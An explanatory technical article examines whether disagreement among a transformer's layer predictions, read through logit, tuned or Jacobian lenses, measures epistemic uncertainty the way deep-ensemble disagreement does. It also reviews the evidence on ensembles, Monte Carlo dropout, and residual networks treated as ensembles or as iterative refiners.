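# Disagreement between transformer layers as a measure of uncertainty

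## Layer predictions and how their disagreement is measured

A transformer is the type of neural network behind nearly all current language models. It passes its input through a stack of layers, often several dozen, and after the last one outputs a probability for each word that could come next. Researchers can also compute such probabilities from the network's state after an earlier layer, such as the tenth or twentieth. These layer predictions often differ from the final output and from each other.

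When a transformer's layers disagree about an answer, the model may lack the knowledge to give it. Deep ensembles, an established method, use disagreement in a similar way. Engineers train several networks separately from different random starts, and disagreement among them marks questions that the training data did not settle. Statisticians call this uncertainty epistemic because it comes from limited knowledge. More data could reduce it, but would not reduce aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from randomness or ambiguity in the outcome itself, as with the next toss of a fair coin.

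*One Model, Two Precisions* (2026) points out that an ensemble requires several trained models and several runs for each question, whereas a single network's layers are available in every run. Layer disagreement is therefore an attractive substitute for an ensemble if it measures the same thing.

### How a transformer arrives at a prediction

A language model first cuts its text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns each token a vector, a long list of numbers. In the largest GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, the list has 1,600 entries. Each layer reads the vector, computes something from it and adds the result back in. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running total the residual stream. For layer number l, the update is

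hₗ = hₗ₋₁ + aₗ + mₗ

where hₗ is the residual stream after the layer. The term aₗ is the output of attention, the part of the layer that brings in information from other tokens in the text. The term mₗ is the output of the feed-forward network, which works on each token's vector separately. Yang, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *TriLens*, write the two terms out and show their order: the feed-forward network reads the stream after the attention output has joined it. Because layers only ever add, the state after any layer is the starting vector plus everything the layers have contributed so far. A later layer can erase an earlier contribution only by adding its negative.

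After the last layer the model rescales the vector. The common method, RMSNorm, divides it by its root-mean-square size and multiplies each entry by a learned factor. An output matrix W then computes one score for every token in the vocabulary (50,257 of them in GPT-2), and a function called softmax turns the scores into positive numbers that add up to one:

pₗ = softmax(W · norm(hₗ))

When l is the last layer, this prediction is the model's ordinary output. The final-layer confidence is the probability the model gives to its top answer. It requires no extra computation, so any more elaborate uncertainty score has to improve on it to be worth using.

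Some recent models depart from the simple update equation. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), a technical report from the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes a residual stream widened into several parallel streams, with learned weights that mix them between layers. *How Does mHC Use Its Residual Streams?* (2026) examined the four streams of one such model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash. A typical attention or feed-forward step in that model effectively uses about two of them, and the streams stay mostly unmixed in layers 22 to 42. To read a layer's prediction from a model like this, a researcher first has to choose how to combine the streams.

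### Three ways to read a layer prediction

The simplest method, the logit lens, applies the output formula above to an earlier layer's state. The blogger nostalgebraist introduced it in 2020 in the post *interpreting GPT*. It gives the output the model would produce if the remaining layers added nothing. On GPT-2, the results often look sensible. For example, after "GPT-3, an aut", the top prediction from intermediate layers is "oreceptor", and later layers replace it with the correct "oregressive".

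Even when a reading is sensible, a token that leads at layer 10 may disappear later, as *PatchLens* (2026) explains, and information that later layers depend on may never appear as a top-ranked token. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) adds that the method is correlational because it recovers information from a state without testing whether the model uses it.

A more serious problem for measuring disagreement is that layers can represent the same information in different coordinates. The original post illustrated this with a thought experiment in which each layer first rotates the vector and every following layer is adapted to the rotation. The network computes exactly what it did before and loses no information. However, the output matrix is suited to the last layer's coordinates, so applying it to the intermediate states produces nonsense. A logit lens would then show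 large disagreement between layers that contain the same information about the answer. Real transformers have some tendency to keep their coordinates, but this isn't guaranteed. The tendency arises because each layer adds to the existing vector and because training usually penalises large weights, which favours many small changes over a few big ones.

Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, measured the mismatch by averaging the logit-lens predictions over a large body of text and comparing the result with the model's average final output. For most layers of GPT-Neo-2.7B, the gap was 4 to 5 bits. The same comparison between the final outputs of two different models, Pythia 160M and the roughly 75 times larger Pythia 12B, gave 0.0068 bits. Missing information is a poor explanation for a gap this large, since a layer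 with little information could still get the overall frequency of each token right. In more than half the layers of two other models, BLOOM and OPT 125M, the top logit-lens token was often the input token.

Their remedy, the tuned lens, inserts a small learned correction for each layer. It multiplies the state by a matrix Aₗ, adds a vector bₗ, and then applies the logit lens:

tuned lensₗ(hₗ) = logit lens(Aₗhₗ + bₗ)

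The researchers leave the model unchanged and fit Aₗ and bₗ to bring the reading as close as possible to the model's final output. They don't use correct answers in the fitting, which removes one reason the correction might pick up knowledge that the model does not use. At layer 18 of Pythia 410M, the directions in the residual stream that most affected the tuned lens tended to be the ones that most affected the model (a rank correlation of 0.89).

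The correction can also distort the predictions. Because it is trained to match the final output, it may hide a real intermediate step and make the layers seem to agree more than they do. The choice of lens also changes which tokens appear. *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (2025) found that very common tokens dominate the early layers under the tuned lens, while most of the top tokens under the logit lens are rarer. Its further tests favoured the tuned lens, but that result does not hold for every kind of input. *LatentLens* (2026) compared how many interpretable readings the two lenses gave on image patches that a vision encoder feeds into a language model. The tuned lens did worse than the logit lens on three of four model pairs. On one of them, it did better in early layers but 31 to 44 percentage points worse in layers 24 to 31.

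Anthropic's *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* introduces a newer correction, the Jacobian lens. It replaces all the later layers with one matrix, which holds the effect of a small change in the state on the final state, averaged across a thousand prompts. That average includes effects on later tokens as well as the next one, so the lens shows what the model is disposed to produce at some point, which is less specific than a prediction of this answer.

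An exit head is a separate classifier that engineers attach to an intermediate layer and train to predict the final target, such as the correct label. It learns its own coordinates, so the layers don't need to share any. But because it trains on correct labels, it can extract information that the model's later layers don't use, and its accuracy then partly reflects the head's own learning. The head is tiny for a task with two or ten possible labels, but it grows with the vocabulary. A full set of output weights for one layer of the largest GPT-2 would contain about 80 million numbers, compared with 2.6 million for a tuned-lens matrix. Belrose and colleagues found that such weights took longer to train and often predicted worse.

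### Measuring disagreement on one example

An invented model has five layers and only three possible answers to the prompt "The capital of Australia is". One of the methods above yields the layer predictions in this table, where the last column gives a distance defined below.

| Layer | Canberra | Sydney | Melbourne | Top answer | JSD to final layer (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.30 | Sydney | 0.20 |
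| 2 | 0.45 | 0.35 | 0.20 | Canberra | 0.10 |
| 3 | 0.35 | 0.55 | 0.10 | Sydney | 0.16 |
| 4 | 0.60 | 0.35 | 0.05 | Canberra | 0.04 |
| 5 | 0.80 | 0.15 | 0.05 | Canberra | 0 |

The crudest measure counts how often the top prediction changes from one layer to the next, which is three times in the table. A related measure is prediction depth, the layer from which the top prediction no longer changes, which is layer 4 in the table. Both ignore how narrow a lead was, and both depend heavily on the lens. Belrose and colleagues correlated the prediction depth of test questions with the point in training at which the model had settled on its answers to them. On a task of spotting duplicate questions, using the same model and questions, the correlation was 0.585 with the tuned lens and −0.340 with the logit lens.

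Jensen–Shannon divergence (JSD) uses the whole distribution. It builds on entropy, H(p) = −Σ p log₂ p, which measures in bits how spread out a distribution is. The JSD of two distributions p and q is the entropy of their average minus the average of their entropies:

JSD(p, q) = H((p + q)/2) − ½H(p) − ½H(q)

For layers 1 and 5, the averaged distribution is 0.55, 0.275 and 0.175, with an entropy of 1.43 bits. The two layers' own entropies are 1.57 and 0.88 bits, which average 1.23 bits, 0.20 bits less than the entropy of the averaged distribution. This difference ranges from 0 when the two distributions are identical to 1 bit when they have no answer in common. The same calculation across all five layers gives 0.13 bits. Users of ensembles compute this quantity across separately trained networks.

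Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026) chose the JSD to the final layer in *Think Deep, Not Just Long* because it is symmetric and bounded. They call a token settled at the first layer where this distance drops to 0.5 or less, even if it rises again later. By that rule, the Canberra example settles at layer 1, before its top answer changes three times. The threshold is less lenient than it looks in this example, because larger distances are easier to reach with a vocabulary of tens of thousands of tokens, but settling depth and prediction depth can clearly differ.

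A third measure is how much the probability of one answer, usually the model's final answer, varies across layers. Canberra's probability averages 0.50 over the five layers, with a standard deviation of 0.18. If the correct answer to a second question leads at every layer, with probabilities of 0.40, 0.50, 0.60, 0.80 and 0.95, the top answer never changes and the prediction depth is 1, but the standard deviation is 0.20. This measure therefore shows more disagreement on the second question, even though the top answer changes only on the first, because it counts a steady rise in confidence as disagreement.

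The table also reflects a choice to leave out all but three tokens. *On the Effect of Uncertainty on Layer-wise Inference Dynamics* (Kim, Yoo and Oh, 2025) does the same with multiple-choice questions by applying softmax only to the scores of the answer letters. This makes layers easy to compare, but it can make a layer appear to favour an answer when it gives almost no probability to any of them. For example, if an early layer gives two letters probabilities of 0.0006 and 0.0004, with almost everything else on unrelated tokens, the rescaled figures are 60 and 40 percent.

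TriLens records the entropy of each layer's prediction, which measures how widely that layer's probability is spread across the possible answers, not how much the layers disagree. If two layers each put all their probability on a different answer, both entropies are zero even though the layers disagree completely.

The other measure is cosine distance, which is one minus the cosine of the angle between two layers' state vectors. It compares representations, which can differ without changing the prediction. Suppose a state has three coordinates, and the output matrix scores answer A by the first, scores answer B by the second, and ignores the third. The states (3, 0, 4) and (3, 0, −4) give identical predictions despite a cosine distance of 1.28, while (0.1, 0, 5) and (0, 0.1, 5) give different top answers at a distance of only 0.0004. Elhage and colleagues found something similar in real models,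 where output matrices mostly interact with a small fraction of the residual stream's dimensions.

### Judging an uncertainty score

Most studies judge such scores by AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which here is the chance that a random wrong answer scores higher than a random correct one. For example, if two wrong answers have disagreement scores of 0.30 and 0.10, and two correct answers have scores of 0.20 and 0.05, the wrong answer scores higher in three of the four possible wrong-correct pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75. Random scores would give 0.5 on average. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so squaring all of them would not change it.

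A model is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. For example, about 80 percent of the answers to which it gives 80 percent confidence should be right. A model that reports 70 percent confidence for every answer and is right 70 percent of the time is perfectly calibrated, but its AUROC is 0.5 because its confidence doesn't distinguish right answers from wrong ones. Layer disagreement scores are not probabilities, so calibration doesn't apply to them until someone fits a rule on separate data to convert them into error rates.

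Uncertainty scores are often used for selective answering, where the system abstains on the inputs with the highest uncertainty. *Mutual Colormap Dependence* (2026) describes the trade-off between how many predictions a model makes and how many of them are wrong. In the example of four answers, abstaining on the one with score 0.30 cuts the error rate from a half to a third. Also abstaining on the next, at 0.20, removes a correct answer and brings the error rate back to a half. Researchers often summarize the curve of error rate against share of questions answered by the area under it. The same paper cites a criticism that this area gives too much weight to confident failures.

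### The argument from ensembles to layers

The case for reading layer disagreement as epistemic uncertainty rests on an analogy with ensembles, which some recent work makes explicit. Liu, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Forward-Forward Learning for Regression*, train a network (not a transformer) in which each layer has its own training target and makes its own numerical prediction. They estimate epistemic uncertainty by the weighted variance of these predictions, and cite ensembles as the precedent. Gao, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Dual-Side Uncertainty Estimation*, do something similar with a model that handles images and text. They blend the states of its last few layers in random proportions, read a prediction from each blend with the logit lens, and average the predictions. They then compute their epistemic score from the entropy of that average at each token.

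Spelled out, the argument has four steps, three premises and a conclusion:

1. Disagreement in a deep ensemble measures epistemic uncertainty. Networks that fit the same data about equally well come apart where the data leave room to do so, and *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* (2026) accordingly treats their spread as the visible part of this uncertainty.
2. The layers of one network form something like an ensemble. Liu, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Alleviating Hallucination in Reasoning Tasks with Training-Free Uncertainty-Guided Steering*, give the usual reason: because every layer adds to a common residual stream, one can view the model as a series of predictors that runs from weak to strong.
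3. The errors of these predictors are independent enough for their disagreement to carry information. *Forward-Forward Learning for Regression* relies on something of the kind when it combines early and late layers to dilute the peculiar errors of any single one.
4. Disagreement among the layers therefore tracks the same uncertainty as disagreement in a deep ensemble, and is high on the questions that the training data left open.

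## What disagreement in a deep ensemble says about uncertainty

The argument's first premise is that disagreement among the separately trained networks in an ensemble measures epistemic uncertainty. If that is wrong, there is little reason to believe that disagreement among layers measures it.

*Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles* (Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell, 2016) proposed deep ensembles as a simple way to estimate uncertainty. By default, an ensemble has five members with the same architecture, trained on the same data. The members start from different random weights and see the training examples in different random orders. The ensemble's prediction is the plain average of the members' probabilities. Older ensemble methods often gave each member its own random sample of the data, drawn with replacement, so each member saw only about 63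 percent of the distinct examples. In the paper's experiments, this sampling made results worse, and random starting weights and shuffling gave the members enough variety without it.

### The Bayesian model average

Ordinary training settles on one set of weights. Bayesian inference instead gives every possible setting w a probability, p(w | D), called the posterior. It is higher the better the setting explains the training data D and the more plausible the setting was beforehand. The prediction for an input x then averages over all settings:

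p(y | x, D) = ∫ p(y | x, w) p(w | D) dw

This is the Bayesian model average. Wilson and Izmailov (2020) argue in *Bayesian Deep Learning and a Probabilistic Perspective of Generalization* that it makes the most difference for models like neural networks, because many settings of the weights fit the training data well but give different answers on new inputs. Nobody can compute the integral exactly for a large network, so a deep ensemble replaces it with the average over a few trained networks.

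The uncertainty of the averaged prediction splits into two parts, as Kirsch (2024), in *(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles*, sets out:

entropy of the average = mutual information + average entropy of the members

The mutual information is how much uncertainty about the answer would fall, on average, if we learned which model was right. For an ensemble, it equals the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the members' predictions. It counts as epistemic because more data would narrow down the plausible models. The average entropy counts as aleatoric because it would remain even if we knew the right model.

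Three pairs of networks choosing between two answers show the difference:

| Member 1 | Member 2 | Total uncertainty (bits) | Average entropy (bits) | Disagreement (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50/50 | 50/50 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 70/30 | 30/70 | 1 | 0.88 | 0.12 |
| 90/10 | 10/90 | 1 | 0.47 | 0.53 |

The averaged prediction is 50/50 in every row, so it can't distinguish the rows. The first row is what two networks should produce for a fair coin. In the last row, both networks are confident but at most one has the right probabilities, which suggests that the data weren't enough to determine the answer.

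The accuracy of this split depends on the members, however, so zero disagreement does not prove that a question is inherently random. For example, two networks that never learned which of two towns is a region's capital may both give each town a probability of 50%. The formula then assigns the whole bit to aleatoric uncertainty, even though one sentence in the training data would have removed it.

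### Random starts as samples from the posterior

Training adjusts a neural network's weights step by step to reduce the error. The error surface has many separate valleys, so different starting points lead to different solutions, as *Feature Space Particle Inference for Neural Network Ensembles* (2022) explains. In Bayesian terms, each valley is a mode of the posterior, a region of weights that fit the data well. Many other approximations of the posterior cover only the area around one mode.

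Wilson and Izmailov conclude that a deep ensemble is a form of approximate Bayesian model averaging. They don't claim that its members are true samples from the posterior. They think an accurate average doesn't require such samples, and that a few good networks from different modes can be more useful than many similar ones from the same mode.

*Bayesian Deep Learning for Discrete Choice* (2025) points out that a plain average treats every trained network as equally probable, even though the modes may differ greatly in posterior probability and two training runs may end in the same mode. According to the research reviewed in *Am I Confused or Is This Confusing?* (2025), even an infinitely large ensemble does not converge to the true posterior, because training restricts its members to the modes.

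*Deep Ensembles Secretly Perform Empirical Bayes* (2025) argues instead that ensembles average exactly over a posterior. It relies on empirical Bayes, in which the data also determine the prior (the plausibility of each setting of the weights before training). This may justify calling ensembles Bayesian, but it doesn't show that five networks represent the many others that would have fitted the data equally well.

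*What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?* (2021) compared deep ensembles with a much more faithful sample of the posterior, obtained by Hamiltonian Monte Carlo. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, this reference method took as much computation as 60 million ordinary passes through the training data. A deep ensemble gave the same top answer as the reference on 91.5 percent of test images, against 85.5 percent for a single network. Separate runs of the reference method agreed with each other on only 94.0 percent, so the ensemble closed about 70 percent of the gap between a single network and that level of agreement. The results were similar for the distance between predicted probabilities, which was 0.190 from the reference for a single network, 0.115 for the ensemble and 0.074 between runs of the reference method.

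But the closer approximation to the posterior was sometimes less useful. On images with added blur, noise and similar damage, the reference method was right 70.9 percent of the time, compared with 77.0 percent for the deep ensemble. *On Local Posterior Structure in Deep Ensembles* (2025) found that adding a Bayesian approximation around each ensemble member improved performance on unfamiliar data at the expense of performance on familiar data, where large plain ensembles still did better. It therefore makes more sense to judge a substitute for an ensemble by how useful it is in practice than by how closely it matches an ideal posterior.

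### Monte Carlo dropout

Monte Carlo dropout needs only one trained network, so it takes less compute than training a deep ensemble. Dropout is a training technique that switches off random parts of the network at each step. Engineers leave it on after training, run the same input several times and treat the varying outputs as the predictions of an ensemble.

The variants produced by dropout all come from one parent network, which may represent only one mode of the posterior. *A systematic evaluation of uncertainty quantification techniques in deep learning* (2025) mentions this as a possible reason why studies often report better uncertainty estimates from deep ensembles. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues question whether dropout approximates the posterior, because any sensible approximation has to depend on the training data, and engineers may choose the dropout rate without using those data.

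One use of Monte Carlo dropout is easy to confuse with layer disagreement. Hossain, Dipta and colleagues (2026), in *UAT-LITE*, apply it to BERT-type models, which are transformers that classify text, and divide the variance of the final prediction among the layers. The share of layer l comes from

Vₗ = E[Var(ŷ | hₗ₋₁)]

where ŷ is the final prediction and hₗ₋₁ the state that enters the layer. The formula holds that state fixed, varies the dropout noise in layer l and measures how much the final prediction changes. If one turns dropout off, every Vₗ is zero, but the predictions read from the layers can still differ as much as they did in the Canberra example. The method measures variance across repeated runs, not variance between layers.

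The shares also differ very little between the researchers' two examples. Layers 9 to 11 contribute 12.5 percent each for a question that the accompanying text can't answer, and 12.6 percent each for one that it can. No other share differs by more than 0.2 percentage points. Hossain and colleagues interpret the late-layer share as unresolved ambiguity in the first case and confident reasoning in the second, but these figures give no basis for that distinction. Because the shares always add up to 100 percent, they also wouldn't show a difference in the total.

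The same study shows that calibration can improve without better detection of errors. It measures calibration by the average gap between confidence and accuracy, which was 0.107 for an ordinary BERT model across three tasks. An ensemble of five models and Monte Carlo dropout with ten runs both reduced the gap to 0.089. Temperature scaling, which divides the output scores by one number fitted on separate data, reduced it to 0.037 but hardly changed which answers the model was most confident about. On MNLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another, the area under the curve of error rate against share of questions answered was 0.1446 before scaling and 0.1441 after (lower is better). Monte Carlo dropout scored 0.1478, slightly worse than the unmodified model.

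### Whether ensemble disagreement adds anything

The usual explanation for the success of ensembles is that training data constrain the members on familiar inputs but leave them free to differ on unfamiliar ones. Abe, Buchanan and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?* with five-member ensembles, ten trained on CIFAR-10 and three on ImageNet, a larger collection of photographs. The unfamiliar inputs were images from other sources and artificially damaged images.

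The researchers measured disagreement as variance, and it was higher on the unfamiliar images. But the members were also less certain individually. When the researchers compared images on which the members were equally unsure on average, the variance was almost the same for familiar and unfamiliar ones. The remaining differences were a few percentage points at most or not statistically significant. In their analysis of exact Bayesian inference, by contrast, the variance stayed higher on unfamiliar inputs after they controlled for noise in the observations. They conclude that ensemble members are not true posterior samples, and advise caution in using ensembles to separate epistemic from aleatoric uncertainty.

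They also asked what the variance does measure. The Brier score is the squared distance between a prediction and the correct answer, and for this score

average loss of the members − loss of the ensemble = variance of the members

In the 90/10 example, if the first answer is correct, the members' losses are 0.02 and 1.62, which average 0.82. The ensemble's loss is 0.50. The difference, 0.32, equals the variance, so disagreement measures how much averaging helps on that input. A larger single network helped on much the same inputs. Abe and colleagues compared the gain from combining four small networks with the gain from one wider network of similar accuracy, image by image. The gains had a correlation of 0.81 on familiar images and 0.76 on unfamiliar ones.

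Later theory supports this comparison. *Theoretical Limitations of Ensembles in the Age of Overparameterization* (Dern, Cunningham and Pleiss, 2024) analyzes simple models in which only the output weights are trained, on top of fixed random features. When such models have more parameters than they need to fit the data, an infinitely large ensemble of them makes the same predictions as one infinitely wide model. *Pathologies of Predictive Diversity in Deep Ensembles* (Abe, 2023) reports an experiment with nearly 600 ensembles, in which training methods that encourage disagreement helped small networks but harmed large ones.

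Networks trained from different random starts do not always disagree much. *Do Deep Ensembles Actually Capture Uncertainty in Graph Neural Networks?* (2026) tested ensembles of networks for graph data, such as molecules, and found disagreement close to zero while aleatoric uncertainty remained large. The ensembles' gains seemed to come mainly from averaging out training noise. Kirsch also reports that disagreement shrinks as networks become wider.

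Abe and colleagues still recommend ensembles as a reliable way to improve a model, and *Am I Confused or Is This Confusing?* stresses the mathematical guarantee that, under the usual measures of loss, an ensemble does at least as well as its average member. Kirsch defends mutual information as the measure that best captures what a model could learn from more data. The 2022 result compares averages over groups of images, so disagreement may still help identify errors on individual images. An ensemble's members can be equally unsure about two images but disagree more about one of them, and that may be the image the ensemble gets wrong.

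In *On the Usefulness of Deep Ensemble Diversity for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Xia and Bouganis (2022) set a harder task. They trained five networks on 200 ImageNet classes and tested whether uncertainty scores could identify images from outside those classes. AUROC here measures how well a score separates unfamiliar images from familiar ones.

| Score | Mean AUROC over nine sets of unfamiliar images (%) |
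|---|---|
| Entropy of a single network | 86.0 |
| Mutual information of the ensemble | 83.5 |
| Average entropy of the members | 88.1 |
| Entropy of the averaged prediction | 88.2 |

The disagreement score did worse than a single network. The ensemble's advantage came from averaging five uncertainty estimates, each of which made different mistakes. Xia and Bouganis attribute the poor result to members having to be confident to disagree strongly. In the table of 50/50, 70/30 and 90/10 pairs, for example, two members at 70/30 and 30/70 favour opposite answers, but their disagreement is only 0.12 bits. Unfamiliar images made the members unsure, which limited how much they could disagree.

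The one exception was a set of images chosen because a trained network is wrongly confident about them. Mutual information was the best score on this set, so disagreement seems most useful where a model's own confidence is unreliable.

### Current estimates for language models

Training five copies of a large language model is too expensive for almost everyone, so researchers now look for other sources of disagreement. *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification* (Hamidieh, Thost and colleagues, 2026) uses an ensemble of five existing models, including Llama, Mistral and Qwen. Each has 7 to 9 billion parameters and comes from a different developer.

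One method samples several answers from the model under test and computes how much they differ in meaning, which gives the aleatoric score. It then computes how much the model's answers differ from those of the whole group of models, which gives the total. The epistemic score is the total minus the aleatoric score. If a model always gives the same wrong answer while the other models give different ones, its aleatoric score is zero but its epistemic score is high.

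The epistemic score resembles mutual information but can be negative. For example, a model might give answer A in 60 percent of its samples and B in 40 percent, while the comparison models always answer A. The model's own answers then differ from each other in 48 percent of pairs, and they differ from the comparison models' answers in 40 percent. If identical answers have a similarity of one and different answers zero, the epistemic score is 0.40 − 0.48 = −0.08.

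For a fair comparison, both methods used ten answers per question. The total score used two from each of the five models, and the aleatoric score used ten from one model. Over ten tasks, the total score was better on average at separating wrong answers from correct ones. The AUROC rose by 0.15 on HotpotQA, whose questions require several facts, and by 0.13 on translation from German. The method also helped with two larger commercial models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. The AUROC rose from 0.59 to 0.70 for GPT-4o and from 0.53 to 0.58 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

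The epistemic score was most useful when the model seemed most confident. Among the 5 percent of answers with the lowest aleatoric scores, it was clearly higher for wrong answers than for correct ones. Used alone, it often predicted errors poorly. On TriviaQA, the area under the curve of error rate against share of questions answered (lower is better) was 0.254 for the aleatoric score, 0.343 for the epistemic score and 0.208 for their sum. The method also worked poorly on summaries, because a text can have many good summaries. Models that share training data may also agree on the same wrong answer.

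The five models were trained on different data, unlike random restarts of one model, so one may encode a fact that another lacks. On TriviaQA, the benefit grew when the comparison model was larger and more capable. Some of the improvement therefore comes from outside knowledge, which the layers of a single network can't supply.

Park, Yeom and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Epistemic Uncertainty Estimation for Large Language Models via Knowledge Distillation*, build an ensemble from draft models. These are small models that some systems already use to propose the next few tokens, which the large model then checks. The estimate for each token has two parts:

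JSD among the drafts + KL(average of the drafts ‖ average of the target models)

KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one distribution is from another and, unlike JSD, depends on their order. The second part is needed because small drafts may agree with each other and still be far from the large model. To avoid running several versions of the large model, the researchers train one more model to imitate the average of those versions.

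The large model was an 8-billion-parameter Llama, and the six drafts had 3 billion parameters each. Each draft learned from a different portion of the large model's answers to GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. This training reduced the typical error of the estimate from 0.3266 to 0.2036. When the drafts had different random starts but not separate data, their disagreement fell to almost zero.

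The more accurate estimate was no better for finding wrong answers. Its AUROC was 0.7839, compared with 0.7853 for the untrained drafts and 0.7823 for a method that repeatedly disturbs the large model. With 1-billion-parameter drafts, the AUROC was 0.7781, using 58 percent of the computation needed to disturb the large model.

This experiment took its "true" uncertainty from three copies of the large model with random noise added to their weights. Park and colleagues treat these copies as posterior samples. Hamidieh and colleagues use noisy copies of one model as their example of an ensemble with too little variety, because the copies can all share the original's mistakes. The drafts therefore learned to imitate sensitivity to noise, and the experiment doesn't show whether they would match separately trained large models.

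### Four tests for a substitute

The first premise survives only in a weaker form. Confident disagreement between separately trained networks is good evidence that the data left a question open. Agreement is much weaker evidence that the data settled it, since the members may all be unsure or share the same error. Imitating an ensemble's score is thus not enough for a substitute such as layer disagreement. It should pass four tests:

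1. **It ranks errors above correct answers.** The AUROC for errors should be clearly above 0.5. The draft models show why this needs its own measurement: a closer match to a reference value of uncertainty did not find more errors.
2. **It adds to final-layer confidence.** Among answers with the same confidence, the wrong ones should have higher scores, or a combination of score and confidence should do better than confidence alone on new questions. The score does not have to win by itself. On TriviaQA, cross-model disagreement was the weaker of two scores and still improved their sum.
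3. **It rises on unfamiliar inputs.** A fair comparison uses familiar and unfamiliar inputs with similar confidence. Otherwise, as Abe and colleagues found with ensembles, the rise may only repeat what the individual predictions already show.
4. **It falls with relevant training data but does not respond to mere randomness in the outcome.** Researchers can check the first half by training the model on more examples of a topic and measuring the score again. For the second half, they need questions with known odds, such as the toss of a fair coin, on which a model that has learned the odds should get a low score. This test separates epistemic uncertainty from general difficulty, and a high AUROC for errors can't replace it, because a model also gets many coin tosses wrong.

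## Whether a single residual network contains an ensemble

The second premise is that the layers of one network form something like an ensemble. Researchers have looked for ensembles inside single networks for about ten years, but they have defined the members differently. Some count the paths by which information can travel from input to output. Others count smaller networks within the width of a large one (the number of units in each layer). Layer disagreement relies on a third version, in which the members are the layer predictions, but most of the evidence concerns paths and width.

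### Paths through the network

In a residual network, each block adds its output to a running total, as transformer layers do. Veit, Wilber and Belongie (2016), in *Residual Networks Behave Like Ensembles of Relatively Shallow Networks*, studied image classifiers of this type. For three blocks f₁, f₂ and f₃ and a starting state y₀, they write the final state as

y₃ = y₀ + f₁(y₀) + f₂(y₀ + f₁(y₀)) + f₃(y₀ + f₁(y₀) + f₂(y₀ + f₁(y₀)))

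Each block's input is added to its output, so information can go through the block or skip it. Three blocks therefore give 8 paths, and n blocks give 2ⁿ. Removing one block removes half of the paths. A network without these additions has only one path, and removing any layer breaks it.

The researchers removed individual layers or blocks from trained networks, then tested the networks on CIFAR-10 without retraining. Removing any layer from a 15-layer network without residual connections reduced its accuracy to chance. In a 110-layer residual network with 54 blocks, removing one block usually made no noticeable difference. Removing one of the few blocks that reduce the image's resolution had a modest effect.

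Removing more blocks at once raised the error gradually, from about 6 percent for the full network to around 20 percent after ten removals, and performance dropped severely after twenty. Swapping more random pairs of blocks, which made some late blocks run before early ones, also raised the error gradually.

Veit and colleagues describe this behaviour as ensemble-like because the residual network got a little worse with each block it lost, as an ordinary ensemble does with each member. They state that residual networks are not strict ensembles, and they did not test whether the paths make independent errors or whether the paths' disagreement indicates uncertainty.

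The number of paths is also a poor guide to the number of ensemble members. Removing ten blocks leaves about one path in a thousand, which is still more than 17 trillion. An average over that many independent predictors would hardly change, yet the error roughly tripled. During training, almost all of the gradient, the signal that adjusts the weights, came through paths of 5 to 17 blocks, which make up 0.45 percent of all paths. A new network trained with only 23 randomly chosen blocks at each step, so that it learned mainly from short paths, had an error of 5.96 percent, compared with 6.10 percent for the full network.

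Abdi and Nahavandi (2016), in *Multi-Residual Networks*, replaced depth with parallel branches. Their 14-layer network with ten branches in each block had an error of 6.42 percent, against 6.37 percent for a 110-layer network with the same number of weights. They take this as support for the ensemble view. The result shows that parallel blocks can substitute for much of a network's depth, but the branches were trained together, and the network used only their sum.

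### Refinement as a rival explanation

*Highway and Residual Networks learn Unrolled Iterative Estimation* (Greff, Srivastava and Schmidhuber, 2016) explains the same experiments without treating the network as an ensemble. In this account, the first block of a group roughly estimates some features of the image, and the following blocks improve the estimate. If one block is missing, the next receives a slightly worse estimate of the same features and can still work with it.

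If this account is right, intermediate values should differ from the group's final value by zero on average, and the spread of the differences should shrink from block to block. Greff and colleagues checked this on a 50-layer network with 5,000 images. The spread shrank in all four groups of blocks, and the average difference was close to zero in the first three. In the fourth, the intermediate values were too low. *Residual Connections Encourage Iterative Inference* (2017) gives a mathematical reason to expect refinement, because training encourages each block to move the state in the direction that reduces the loss. In its experiments, some blocks learned new features, but most refined existing ones.

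Both explanations predict that a network can still work after a block is removed, so the removal experiments don't show which is right. The answer matters for uncertainty, because ensemble members reach their answers separately, while under refinement a later estimate starts from an earlier one. The difference between those two estimates shows how much the blocks in between changed the earlier one.

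The experiments give similar results on transformers. Belrose and colleagues removed one layer at a time and found that only the first was crucial. Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024), in *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, removed layers and swapped neighbouring ones in GPT-2 and Pythia models. The models kept 72 to 95 percent of their original accuracy, though changes to the first layer were again disastrous. Lad and colleagues hypothesise that the second half of a model works by "prediction ensembling", in which the outputs of many sub-networks combine to predict the next token. The sub-networks they have in mind are neurons and other components, not layer predictions.

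Layers that tolerate reordering don't necessarily do the same job. A layer may work in a neighbour's position even if the neighbour can't replace it. *No Free Swap* (Garcia, 2026) compared exchanging two layers' positions to overwriting one layer with a copy of the other. In every model tested, exchanging layers changed the output no more than overwriting did. The paper also used both changes as tests of which layers were safe to remove. On the language model Qwen3-8B, the tests selected different layers, and removing those selected by the exchange test did several times less damage. On Llama-3.1-8B, the two selections were about equally good.

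*Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar* (Liu, Kangaslahti and colleagues, 2026) gives more direct evidence of averaging. It analyzes about 200 training results from the Chinchilla family of language models and finds that the depth-dependent part of the loss fell roughly in inverse proportion to the number of layers (fitted exponent 1.2 ± 0.3). Averaging would explain this. If each of n layers estimates the same overall change to the state with an independent error, the error of the average shrinks as 1/√n, and the loss, which grows with the square of that error, shrinks as 1/n.

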